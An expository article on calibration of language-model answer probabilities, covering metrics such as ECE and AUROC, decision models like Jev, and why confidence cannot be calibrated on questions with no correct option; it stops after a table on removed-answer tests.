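# Calibration of language-model answer probabilities on questions with no correct option or no available knowledge

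## Answer probabilities and what calibration means

Given any text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. When the text is a multiple-choice question, those probabilities can serve as probabilities for the listed answers. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the answers are right. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct, and the same holds for every other probability.

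Calibration matters because people and software act on the probabilities. A help desk, for example, may automatically accept answers above some threshold and send the rest to staff. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, point out that a calibrated model that answers only when its probability exceeds 1 − ε will be wrong at most a fraction ε of the time. With a threshold of 0.95, no more than one accepted answer in twenty should be wrong.

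Most tests of calibration use questions whose answer options include the correct one. In other cases, the correct answer may be missing from the options, the question may be about a person who never existed, or the answer may depend on an event later than the model's training data. The model still assigns a probability to every option. How useful these probabilities are depends on how they are produced.

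### From scores to probabilities

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. Scores can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into shares of 1. For K options with scores s₁ to s_K, the probability of option i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the shares sum to 1. One question that Plaut and colleagues print is how nitrogen can return to the lithosphere directly from the atmosphere. The arithmetic below uses invented scores for its four options.

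| Option | Score | e^score | Option probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. lightning | 4 | 54.60 | 0.83 |
| B. cellular respiration | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| C. air pollution | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |
| D. condensation | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 65.71 | 1.00 |

The model chooses A, and its confidence, meaning the highest option probability, is 0.83. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from all four scores leaves the last column unchanged, so a model with low scores for every option can have the same confidence as one with high scores for every option.

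The softmax runs over the model's whole vocabulary, not just the four answer letters. To get probabilities for the letters alone, evaluators usually keep the probabilities of the valid letters and divide each by their sum. This discards very little probability, at least in recent models. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, did this for two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found that before this rescaling the valid letters held a median of 0.997 and 1.000 of the probability, respectively.

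### Ways to obtain a probability

Reading the probability of the answer letter takes the least compute of any method, but researchers read it at different points. Plaut and colleagues let the model write a short reply, searched it for the first "A.", "B." or other option letter, and recorded that letter's probability. Deußer and colleagues generated no text and took the probability distribution at the point where the answer would begin. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) also studies models that write out their reasoning first. The letter's probability is then conditional on everything already written, so if the reasoning settles on B, the probability of B is close to 1 even when the reasoning is weak.

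Letter probabilities have other known weaknesses. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, review earlier work in which the order of the options and the wording of their labels shifted the probabilities. In models trained to follow instructions, the most probable first letter can also differ from the answer the model would write.

Another approach presents a single candidate answer and asks whether it is true, so the probability of "yes" against "no" applies to that answer alone. Four options require four such questions, and the four probabilities of "yes" need not sum to 1. This can help or hurt calibration. Tang and Zheng cite a study simulating survey populations in which asking one yes/no question per option, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, gave much better calibrated results than asking for a direct choice among the options. When Deußer and colleagues asked yes/no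 questions about many labels at once, most of them rare, the model Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.209, although "yes" was correct only 4.1% of the time.

The model can also write its confidence as a number when asked a question such as "how sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" This is called stated confidence. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it is attractive for commercial chat models, though Yaldiz and colleagues think the extra prompting takes too many resources for large or time-critical applications. They also list sampling methods, which ask the same question many times and measure how far the answers agree, with each repetition adding computation.

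### Decision models

Since September 2026 developers have also been able to get option probabilities from decision models. A decision model takes text or data, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The company TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first model sold as a decision model, on September 15. Six more companies followed within three weeks, according to AI Central's *The Decision Engine*. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that Jev accepts three kinds of question: a choice among named options, a score on a scale with described levels, and a yes/no question that TypeSafe calls a "Noul", short for Bernoulli.

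In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), TypeSafe's founder promises that all answers come with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores". He describes chat models, by contrast, as overconfident and inconsistent even when a prompt asks for their confidence. He credits a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the method is meant to ensure that answers given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time.

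Outsiders can check Jev's results but not its method. Tang and Zheng note that its architecture, training data and reward are secret, and that TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks. They also found little new in how such models produce probabilities. Several open imitations simply apply a softmax to the scores of the permitted answer letters, and in the 28 early papers Tang and Zheng reviewed, this type of interface did not by itself improve accuracy over ordinary letter probabilities.

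Two better-known developers also offer decision models. Liquid AI's d1 returns a full distribution over the options and a confidence value, so that a program can pass uncertain cases to a larger model or a person, according to iXBT's *Liquid AI выпустила первую модель семейства, которое принимает решения* (2026). OpenAI's Decisions API provides the same kind of interface for GPT-6 Luna, the company's lowest-cost model. It became generally available on October 22, 2026, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). Both articles present the probabilities as a basis for automatic decisions, but neither mentions a promise of calibration like TypeSafe's.

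According to Deußer and colleagues, Jev's documentation defines "confidence" as (K·p_max − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of options and p_max is the highest option probability. Confidence is therefore 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has a probability of 1. In the nitrogen example, a probability of 0.83 becomes a confidence of 0.77. OpenAI's product seems to do something similar. TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) describes a customer complaint for which the billing department gets a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93, as Jev's formula would give with three or four options. A test of calibration has to use the option probability, because comparing confidence with accuracy would show a mismatch caused by the formula.

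### Measuring the match

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. For *n* answers in bins B₁, B₂ and so on, this is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

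Take a model that has answered 20 questions:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 8 of 10 = 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 3 of 6 = 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 2 of 4 = 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the upper two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest. These errors add up instead of cancelling because the formula takes absolute values.

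The choice of bins affects the ECE. Deußer and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Plaut and colleagues use 10 bins with equal numbers of answers. Small differences between ECEs from separate studies therefore mean little.

The Brier score does not use bins. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

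Users often care more about whether wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones, which AUROC measures and the previous two measures do not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. It can also be used to compare questions that have an answer with questions that have none. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not separate the two groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

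A model can do very badly on ECE and perfectly on AUROC. Plaut and colleagues imagine a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. If it gets 60 of 100 questions right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. But every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, and a confidence threshold of 0.85 would remove every error.

Suppose another model also gets 60 of 100 right but reports 0.6 every time. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, so its probabilities are useless for deciding which answers to check. Yet its Brier score is slightly better than the first model's, at 0.24 against 0.262. Post-hoc corrections such as temperature scaling aim to repair the first model's kind of calibration error. They cannot separate the second model's right answers from its wrong ones, because it reports the same probability for all of them.

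### Overconfidence in chat models

Real chat models resemble the model with the very poor ECE, but their calibration is less poor. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on five multiple-choice datasets with two phrasings of the prompt. Most were clearly overconfident. More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 data points, but a sample this small can't rule out a moderate relationship.

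More accurate models, however, tended to be better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. The weakest model, Falcon 7B, got 29% of the questions right and had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. GPT-4 Turbo got 87% right and had an AUROC of 0.86. The researchers also scored a version of the test in which a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one or two for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining. Having models abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold chosen on just 20 labelled questions substantially improved the scores.

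Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that a language model could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but they mainly studied models that had not yet been trained for chat. Plaut and colleagues conclude that chat training distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models.

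The largest change is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning and gets a reward if the final answer is correct. One reason to expect this to harm calibration is that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the probability of the final letter. A correct answer at 0.55 gets the same reward as a correct answer at 0.99. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct letter, uses a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability of that letter. This penalizes confident errors heavily. The penalty is about 0.9 if the model gave the correct letter 0.4, but 4.6 if it gave it 0.01.

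Yaldiz and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 500 training examples per task and four test datasets. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, reinforcement learning reduced the ECE of the original model, but by less than supervised fine-tuning did. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that reinforcement learning "produces extremely overconfident models". For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the ECE was 29.9 points before training, 24.4 after reinforcement learning and 7.4 after supervised fine-tuning.

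If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which allows a rough estimate of how confidence changed. For the smallest model, this gives 67.5 + 29.9 = 97.4% before reinforcement learning and 73.7 + 24.4 = 98.1% after it. Confidence rose by less than a point while accuracy rose by about six. The ECE fell because the model got better at the task while remaining overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues interpret their results the same way.

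They explain that the final letter only records a decision already reached in the reasoning. The original model produces no well-calibrated answers for the reward to reinforce, so more training of the same kind cannot help. A variant of reinforcement learning that directly adjusts the letter's probability cut the ECE by up to 9 points while maintaining accuracy. The supervised fine-tuned models answered immediately, while the others reasoned first, so part of the difference between them may come from the answer format rather than the training.

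### How current models do on answerable questions

Deußer and colleagues report the broadest recent figures. They sent the same 346,009 requests to each of Jev, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. The table gives accuracy and then ECE for six of their 37 datasets.

| Dataset | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.988 / 0.005 | 0.980 / 0.007 | 0.932 / 0.048 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.918 / 0.025 | 0.817 / 0.045 | 0.674 / 0.241 |
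| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.882 / 0.031 | 0.856 / 0.038 | 0.749 / 0.194 |
| Banking77 (customer messages, 77 topics) | 0.797 / 0.087 | 0.774 / 0.094 | 0.670 / 0.267 |
| AfriXNLI (inference, mostly in African languages) | 0.640 / 0.165 | 0.636 / 0.142 | 0.515 / 0.390 |
| Emotion (naming the emotion in a text) | 0.585 / 0.279 | 0.571 / 0.249 | 0.569 / 0.401 |

On familiar material, the better models are well calibrated. Across all 279,925 multiple-choice answers, the ECE was 0.028 for Jev, 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma, whose average confidence was 0.94 although its accuracy was only 73%. Pooling the answers favors Jev because three large datasets supply 63% of them. Averaged over the 33 datasets with a multiple-choice or yes/no question, the ECE was 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen. On that average, TypeSafe's special training gives Jev no visible lead in calibration over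 Qwen, a good open model.

Calibration error tends to be larger on datasets where the models are less accurate. For Jev, Deußer and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.83 between a dataset's accuracy and its ECE, and confidence exceeded accuracy on 20 of the 22 multiple-choice datasets. Confidence therefore falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. Some of the gap on the Emotion dataset probably comes from its labels, which are based on hashtags and are often doubtful.

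On single yes/no questions, Jev's probabilities were off in the other direction. Across eight datasets, its average probability of "yes" was 0.465, but "yes" was correct 51.8% of the time.

Jev's correct answers tended to have higher confidence than its incorrect ones throughout. On Banking77, its accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% when it answered only the half of the messages on which it was most confident.

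The low figures on MMLU are somewhat suspect. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and Jev does not write out intermediate steps, yet it did better on MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects (94.3%) than on the rest (91.3%). Both open models did clearly worse on those subjects. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, although they cannot confirm this. Good calibration on questions from a model's training data is weak evidence that the model will be well calibrated on new ones.

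The study also included no frontier chat model. It tested Qwen with written reasoning turned off, so its figures do not carry over to models that reason before they answer. It tested version 1.13 of Jev, and version 1.14 has since appeared.

Such averages can hide poor calibration in part of the probability range. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), a company blog post, describes a smaller test on part of Banking77. Answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time. Answers given a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time, so a business that treated them as probably right would have been wrong more often than not.

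Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no general promise of calibration can hold for Jev or any other model. Two companies may define spam in the same way but receive very different mail. Jev has no access to either company's mix of messages, so it returns the same probability for the same message to both. A probability of 0.7 can therefore match the frequency of spam at one company but not at the other. The argument implies that calibration is a property of a model and a population of questions together, but it does not establish how large the error will be, and results on ARC and MMLU show that it can be small. A good score on questions that all have a correct option is evidence about questions of that kind.

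## What the right probability is when no option is correct or nothing is known

The usual definition of calibration assumes that one of the options is right. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) writes it as

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = i \mid f(X) = p) = p_i$$

Here f(X) is the list of probabilities that the model returns for a question, and Y is the correct option. Among all questions with the same list of probabilities, the formula requires option i to be correct on a share p_i. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives an example with four options and probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Out of 20 such questions, the first option must be correct on 12, the second on 4, and the third and fourth on 2 each. This makes 20 correct options in total, one for each question.

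The softmax also assumes that every input belongs to one of the listed classes, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the closed-world assumption. When this assumption fails, one can still apply the part of the definition that concerns only the option the model chooses, and require that a share p of the answers given with confidence p count as correct. The right probability then depends on which answers count as correct.

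### The target in each condition

On a none-correct question, all listed options are wrong. Deleting "lightning" from the earlier nitrogen question makes it one. If the scores for cellular respiration, air pollution and condensation stay at 2, 1 and 0, the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cellular respiration rises from 0.11 to 0.67 even though it is still wrong. The calibrated probability is 0 for all three options.

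The expected calibration error (ECE) becomes very simple on a set of such questions. Accuracy is 0 in every bin, so the gap in each bin is just the average confidence there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|0 - \text{conf}(B_m)\right| = \text{mean confidence}$$

The choice of bins no longer matters. The Brier score becomes the average squared confidence. AUROC is undefined within the set because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

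When the subject is invented, the right probability depends on how the researcher scores answers. Suppose a researcher makes up a treaty and asks in which of four years the parties signed it. If the researcher counts every year as wrong, the right probability for each is 0, as on a none-correct question. But the researcher may instead score answers against a hidden key, such as a year in a made-up article that the model never receives. If the researcher drew that year at random from the four, any guess matches it a quarter of the time, so a confidence of 0.25 is calibrated. A model that gives each year a probability of 0.25 has an ECE of 0.25 under the first scoring method and 0 under the second, so an ECE on invented subjects means little unless the researcher also reports the scoring method.

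Answer keys are often not random. If the researcher tends to put the keyed year third, or picks years that sound plausible, a model may agree with the key more than a quarter of the time. Calibrated confidence then equals that higher rate, even though there is no fact to know.

Questions about events after the training cutoff have a correct answer. The model's training data don't contain it, but they do contain information about what usually happens, so the model shouldn't give every option the same probability just because it doesn't know the outcome. For example, a question might ask whether a central bank raised, cut or held its interest rate at a meeting after the cutoff. If the bank held the rate at 70% of earlier meetings and the pattern continues, 0.7 for "held" is calibrated. An even split would be underconfident on "held" by 37 percentage points. If the pattern breaks, 0.7 will be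 wrong for reasons that no model trained before the break could have learned. The outcome may also be one that isn't listed, which makes the question none-correct.

When evidence is missing from the prompt, the right probability for an answer is how often it is correct among cases that look the same in the prompt. For *JevBench*, Feng (2026) wrote 240 artificial cases, such as customer emails and incident reports, and left some facts out on purpose. If a fact is absent, the correct answer to "does the text say X?" is no, while the answer to "is X true?" is unknown. Of the 2,240 answers in the key, 302 are unknown, and Feng leaves them out of the accuracy figures. A calibrated probability for "is X true?" exists in principle, but a tester can check it only by finding out how often X holds in such cases.

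| Condition | What counts as right | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None-correct question | Nothing | 0 |
| Invented subject, no option accepted | Nothing | 0 |
| Invented subject, hidden key | The option that agrees with the key | Rate of agreement; 1/K if the key is random |
| Event after the cutoff | The actual outcome | How often such a guess comes true |
| Evidence missing from the prompt | The answer the full evidence supports | Frequency among cases with the same prompt |

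### Why a model cannot be calibrated on none-correct questions alone

A target of 0 is out of reach for a model that has to spread its probability over the listed options. The argument has four premises:

1. The probabilities of the K listed options sum to 1.
2. The highest of them is therefore at least 1/K. If every option had less than 1/K, the sum would be less than 1.
3. On none-correct questions the chosen option is never right, so accuracy is 0.
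4. Calibration requires that answers with confidence p are right a share p of the time.

When none of the K listed options is correct, a model that must divide its probability among them has an accuracy of 0 but a confidence of at least 1/K. It therefore can't be calibrated on such questions alone, and its ECE is at least 1/K, which is 0.5 with two options, 0.25 with four and 0.1 with ten. This floor falls as wrong options are added, even though they add nothing to what the model knows, so ECEs from none-correct questions with different numbers of options are not directly comparable. In practice, the floor explains only a small part of the miscalibration. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) found mean confidences of 0.49 to 0.87 when three decision models answered lists without a correct option.

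The first premise, that the options' probabilities sum to 1, is the easiest to avoid. It holds for the softmax and for letter probabilities that an evaluator has rescaled. It can even hold for stated confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote a probability for each option, and if these did not sum to 1, the researchers divided each by the total. Suppose a model states 0.05 for each of four options, which would be a sensible reply when none is correct. The division raises each to 0.25, which removes the indication that all four are probably wrong.

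Asking a separate yes/no question about each option avoids the premise that one of them is correct, because "yes" can have a low probability for every option. Refusing to answer also avoids it, and Munot notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions can refuse a question and return no probabilities.

Jev's separate "confidence" field can reach 0. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) describes it as a rescaling of the highest option probability, so even a value of 0 adds no information beyond that probability about whether any option is right.

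The calibration charts in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) use the probabilities of all options instead of only the chosen one. When none of a question's K options is correct, these probabilities always average 1/K, and the share of correct options is always 0. The calibration error over all options is therefore 1/K for every model, whether it splits its probability evenly or puts 0.99 on one wrong answer, which makes this method a poor choice for these questions.

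A model can be perfectly calibrated over a whole set of questions but miscalibrated on both the answerable questions and those with no correct option. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have no correct option, and a model that cannot tell which ones they are answers the other 80 correctly, with a confidence of 0.8 on every question. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it is underconfident by 20 percentage points on the answerable questions and overconfident by 80 on the rest.

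In real data, too, calibration error can differ between a whole dataset and its parts. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) used Jev's yes/no questions to detect alignment failures in AI systems. The ECE was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. Perfect calibration would have given a median of 0.074, because small samples always leave some error. A model can have a low ECE over a mixture of questions and still be very badly calibrated on those with no correct option.

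### Probabilities that assume one option is right

So far we have treated an option's probability as the chance that the option is right. Feng instead treats it as the chance that the option is right *given that one of the options is right*, because a choice question forces an answer. On this reading, putting all the probability on the listed options "does not assert that one of them holds". A question with no correct option therefore can't be used to test calibration, because it doesn't meet the condition.

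TypeSafe has published statements that fit both readings. Munot quotes its documentation: "Higher probability should correspond to a greater chance that the answer is correct." Most customers would take this to mean the plain chance. But *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites TypeSafe's guidance that the probabilities in a choice question only compare the listed options, whereas a yes/no probability can be read by itself.

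The conditional reading is logically sound. If it is correct, the floor of 1/K does not show that the model has made a false claim. It does mean that users need a second number before they can act on the first:

$$P(\text{option right}) = P(\text{option right} \mid \text{one listed option right}) \times P(\text{one listed option right})$$

If an option has a 0.9 probability of being right, conditional on one of the options being right, and there is a 0.4 chance that none is, its unconditional probability is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A system that automatically accepts answers with a conditional probability above 0.95 would do much worse than its owner expects, since an answer at the threshold would be right only 0.95 × 0.6 = 57% of the time. Raising the threshold would not help much, because even an answer with a conditional probability of 1 would be right only 60% of the time.

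The option probabilities do not contain this second number. As the first section explained, adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so a sign that all the options fit badly cancels out if it lowers every score equally. The number has to be estimated separately, and the estimates are still rough. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) compared several on 627 choice questions that offered "none of these", which was the right answer to 146. Using a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of that option caught 25% of the 146 and raised false alarms on 2.5% of the others. A separate measure called absolute adequacy caught 66% but raised false alarms on 29%. Errors of this size matter for the conversion. If the chance of "none" is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.6, a conditional probability of 0.9 could convert to anything from 0.36 to 0.72.

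It is also unclear whether real models fit the conditional reading. If they did, each option would have some underlying chance, and the model would divide each chance by the total. Adding an irrelevant option would change the total but not the odds between the other options.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this in a pre-registered study with 299,463 calls to Jev. They picked bank messages, other user requests and news texts for which Jev gave at least 0.05 to both the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a third label. The odds between the first two shifted every time. After a correction for random variation between calls, even a label from an unrelated domain typically shifted the odds on the two sets of user messages by a factor of about 1.2, though it took at most 0.1% of the probability. With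 255 options, the typical factor was about 2.7. Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev's probabilities are relative to the option list. The results also show that these probabilities can't be calculated by dividing each option's fixed underlying probability by the total for the listed options, as a conditional reading requires.

Munot's results fit the conditional reading better, at least on average. On lists with several correct options, Munot removed the correct option with the highest probability and compared the next correct option's new probability with the value that simple rescaling predicts. For Jev, the predicted probability was 0.72 and the actual probability was 0.71 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On HotpotQA, where the options are passages that may support an answer, the prediction was 0.80 and the result was 0.67. Opposite shifts on individual questions can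 cancel out in these averages, but Rajput and colleagues' measure detects them.

Yes/no questions give another test. If choice probabilities are conditional on the answer being listed and yes/no probabilities are not, then when the answer may be missing, the yes/no probabilities should have the same proportions as the choice probabilities but sum to less than 1. Feng checked this on 21 open models that offer the same kinds of question as Jev. In 464 of 504 tests, the probability of "yes" to "is it this option?" differed from the choice probability by more than 0.05 for at least one option. A missing answer could not explain 429 (92%) of these failures. For questions of the form "is it *not* this option?", it could not explain 85%. It explained more of the failures when Feng replaced one option with "none of the other options", leaving 41% unexplained. Most of the mismatches therefore look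 like inconsistency in the models' answers.

Li and colleagues found the same kind of problem in Jev. They used 160 items with three labels, exactly one of which applied to each item, so the three yes/no probabilities should have summed to 1. On average, they summed to 1.14 for Jev and 0.71 for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Subtracting the sum of the "yes" probabilities from 1 is therefore not a reliable way to get the chance that no option is right. On these items the true value was 0, but the subtraction gives −0.14 for Jev and 0.29 for Qwen. Asking about each option separately also reduced accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues took the option with the highest "yes" probability as the answer, Jev was right 8.7 percentage points less often than on the ordinary choice question.

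### A suppressed "uncertain" share

Even if Jev does not report the probability that it doesn't know the answer, one might be able to infer it. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, September 2026) argues that Jev's choice probabilities contain a hidden "uncertain" share.

The evidence comes from Sys1Cal-v1, a dataset in which the correct probability of every proposition is known. It has 365 examples built from 92 problems. Some state the probability outright, some give counts, and some require a calculation such as Bayes' rule. One example describes a collection of 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs", so a randomly drawn object is a zor with probability 0.8. Porcedda asked about each proposition ten times in each of Jev's three question types and averaged the answers. The yes/no question and the choice between "True" and "False" both give a probability directly. The third type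 is a scale with ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". Porcedda gave the levels evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and used the average value as the probability.

The score is the overlap, 1 − |p̂ − p\*|, where p̂ is the model's probability and p\* is the correct one. If the model answers 0.7 and the correct probability is 0.8, the overlap is 0.9. Unlike ECE, the overlap can be used to check the probability of each proposition individually.

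| Question type | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Jev, yes/no | 0.918 |
| Jev, ten-level scale | 0.886 |
| Jev, choice between True and False | 0.764 |
| Jev, choice after Porcedda's correction | 0.880 |
| SemIf (an open model), choice | 0.629 |

Jev's choice probabilities for "True" were too high, especially for propositions with a correct probability of at least 0.5. Porcedda explains this with three shares, true (T), uncertain (U) and false (F), which sum to 1. The choice question has no place for U, so Jev drops it and rescales the rest:

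$$P_{\text{choice}}(\text{True}) = \frac{T}{T + F} = \frac{T}{1 - U}$$

This is the same operation as in the conditional reading, with "uncertain" in place of "none of the options". Porcedda sets T equal to μ, the average on the ten-level scale, and, having no observations of U, assumes that it has the form μ^α(1 − μ)^β. Fitting the curve to Jev's answers gave α = 0.530 and β = 1.011. For a scale average of 0.4, U is then 0.367 and F is 0.233, so the predicted choice probability is 0.4/0.633 = 0.632. The correction applies the curve in reverse, turning 0.632 back into 0.4, and it raised the mean overlap from 0.764 to 0.880.

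The difference can reverse a decision. In Porcedda's example, a wrong action carries a loss of 100. At a probability of 0.632, acting as if the proposition is true gives the lower expected loss (36.8), while at 0.4, acting as if it is false does (40).

Porcedda also reports a higher mean, 0.931, for a version that keeps the uncertain share, but this version is tested on an easier task. It returns a range from T to T + U, on average 0.292 wide, and gets full marks whenever the correct probability lies inside that range.

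The correction is useful evidence that Jev's choice probabilities are distorted in a regular way, but the evidence for a hidden "I don't know" is much weaker. In Sys1Cal-v1, either "True" or "False" always holds, and the prompt contains everything needed to work out the probability. For a fair coin, the right probability is 0.5 for each answer, with nothing left over for a third option. These data therefore do not show that U measures the chance that all options are wrong.

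The formula takes U entirely out of the share for "False", so the predicted choice probability of "True" is never below the scale average. This raises another doubt, because a simple bias towards the word "True" could produce much the same pattern. Asking the same questions about the negated propositions would help separate the two explanations.

The curve links choice answers to scale answers, so applying it in reverse improves the choice answers mostly by recovering what the scale would have given. This is probably why the corrected overlap of 0.880 is so close to the scale's 0.886. The plain yes/no question does better than both without any correction. Porcedda mentions no held-out examples, so the result may be somewhat worse on new questions, as with any fitted correction. Some of the error may also be bad arithmetic, a known weakness of Jev. Porcedda acknowledges that the model describes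 a relation between two kinds of answer and does not prove that Jev represents a third truth value internally.

### Hard cases

When an option is nearly right, its correct probability depends on the instruction. Suppose a question asks for the boiling point of water at sea level and offers 98, 90, 80 and 70 °C. If the instruction is to choose the closest value, 98 is right and should get a probability near 1. If it is to choose the correct value, the question is none-correct. If it is vague and three graders in ten would accept 98, the calibrated probability for 98 is 0.3. Feng excludes partly right options from one group of tests for a related reason. An answer that fits the partial version also fits the full one, so the options are no longer mutually exclusive.

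A question with several fully correct options has the opposite problem from a question with none. Munot asked which of ten passages support the answer to "who is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin?" Two passages do, one with each player's date of birth, so both should get a probability of 1, which is impossible because the probabilities have to sum to 1. All three decision models gave Rubin's passage more than 0.9 and Sharapova's less than 0.1.

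Faulty answer keys can make a question look none-correct when it isn't. Researchers often create none-correct questions by deleting the option that the key marks as correct. If the key is wrong, they may delete a wrong option and leave the right one. Suppose this happens on 5% of the questions, and a model with a constant confidence of 0.8 picks the right option on all of those. The reported ECE is 0.80, but the true gap is 0.75. This error matters little for a very overconfident model, but more for one close to the floor, where the reported ECE would be 0.25 and the true gap 0.20.

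A disagreement with the answer key does not necessarily mean the key is wrong. When Feng had GPT-5.6 Sol answer 48 of the JevBench questions, its answers matched the key on 85.4% of them. Feng reviewed the seven disagreements and attributed them to ambiguous questions, finding no definite error in either the model's answers or the key. For an ambiguous question, the calibrated probability depends on which interpretation the scorer adopts.

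Whether a question counts as "invented" should depend on whether any text, including the prompt, settles it, rather than on whether its subject is real. Sherlock Holmes never existed, but a question about his London address has a correct answer, 221B Baker Street, and a model should give it a probability close to 1. Arthur Conan Doyle's stories never name Holmes's birthplace, so a question offering four towns has no right answer unless the scorer has made one up. Nobody had written about Porcedda's zors before, but the prompt fixes the right probability of drawing one at exactly 0.8.

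## Confidence when the correct option is removed

Researchers can create a question with no correct option by deleting the right answer from an existing question, then compare the model's confidence on the two versions. If its confidence is 0.95 with the right option and 0.90 without it, the deletion has hardly affected its confidence. In the strictest version of the test, the prompt gives the model no way to reject all the options, such as "none of the above".

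### Tools, passages and court cases

Munot ran this strict version on three decision models: Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The questions came from three datasets. In MetaTool, the task is to identify which software tools a user's request calls for; in HotpotQA, which passages support the answer to a question; and in ECtHR, which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were violated in a case.

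Some lists kept the wrong options that the dataset supplies for the question, while others held options drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. In the earlier question about whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, removing the two players' own passages leaves eight articles about tennis tournaments, most of which mention Rubin. Random passages would probably have nothing to do with tennis.

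The table gives the mean confidence when no option was correct.

| Wrong options offered | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MetaTool, related | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA, random | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, related | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| ECtHR, related | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

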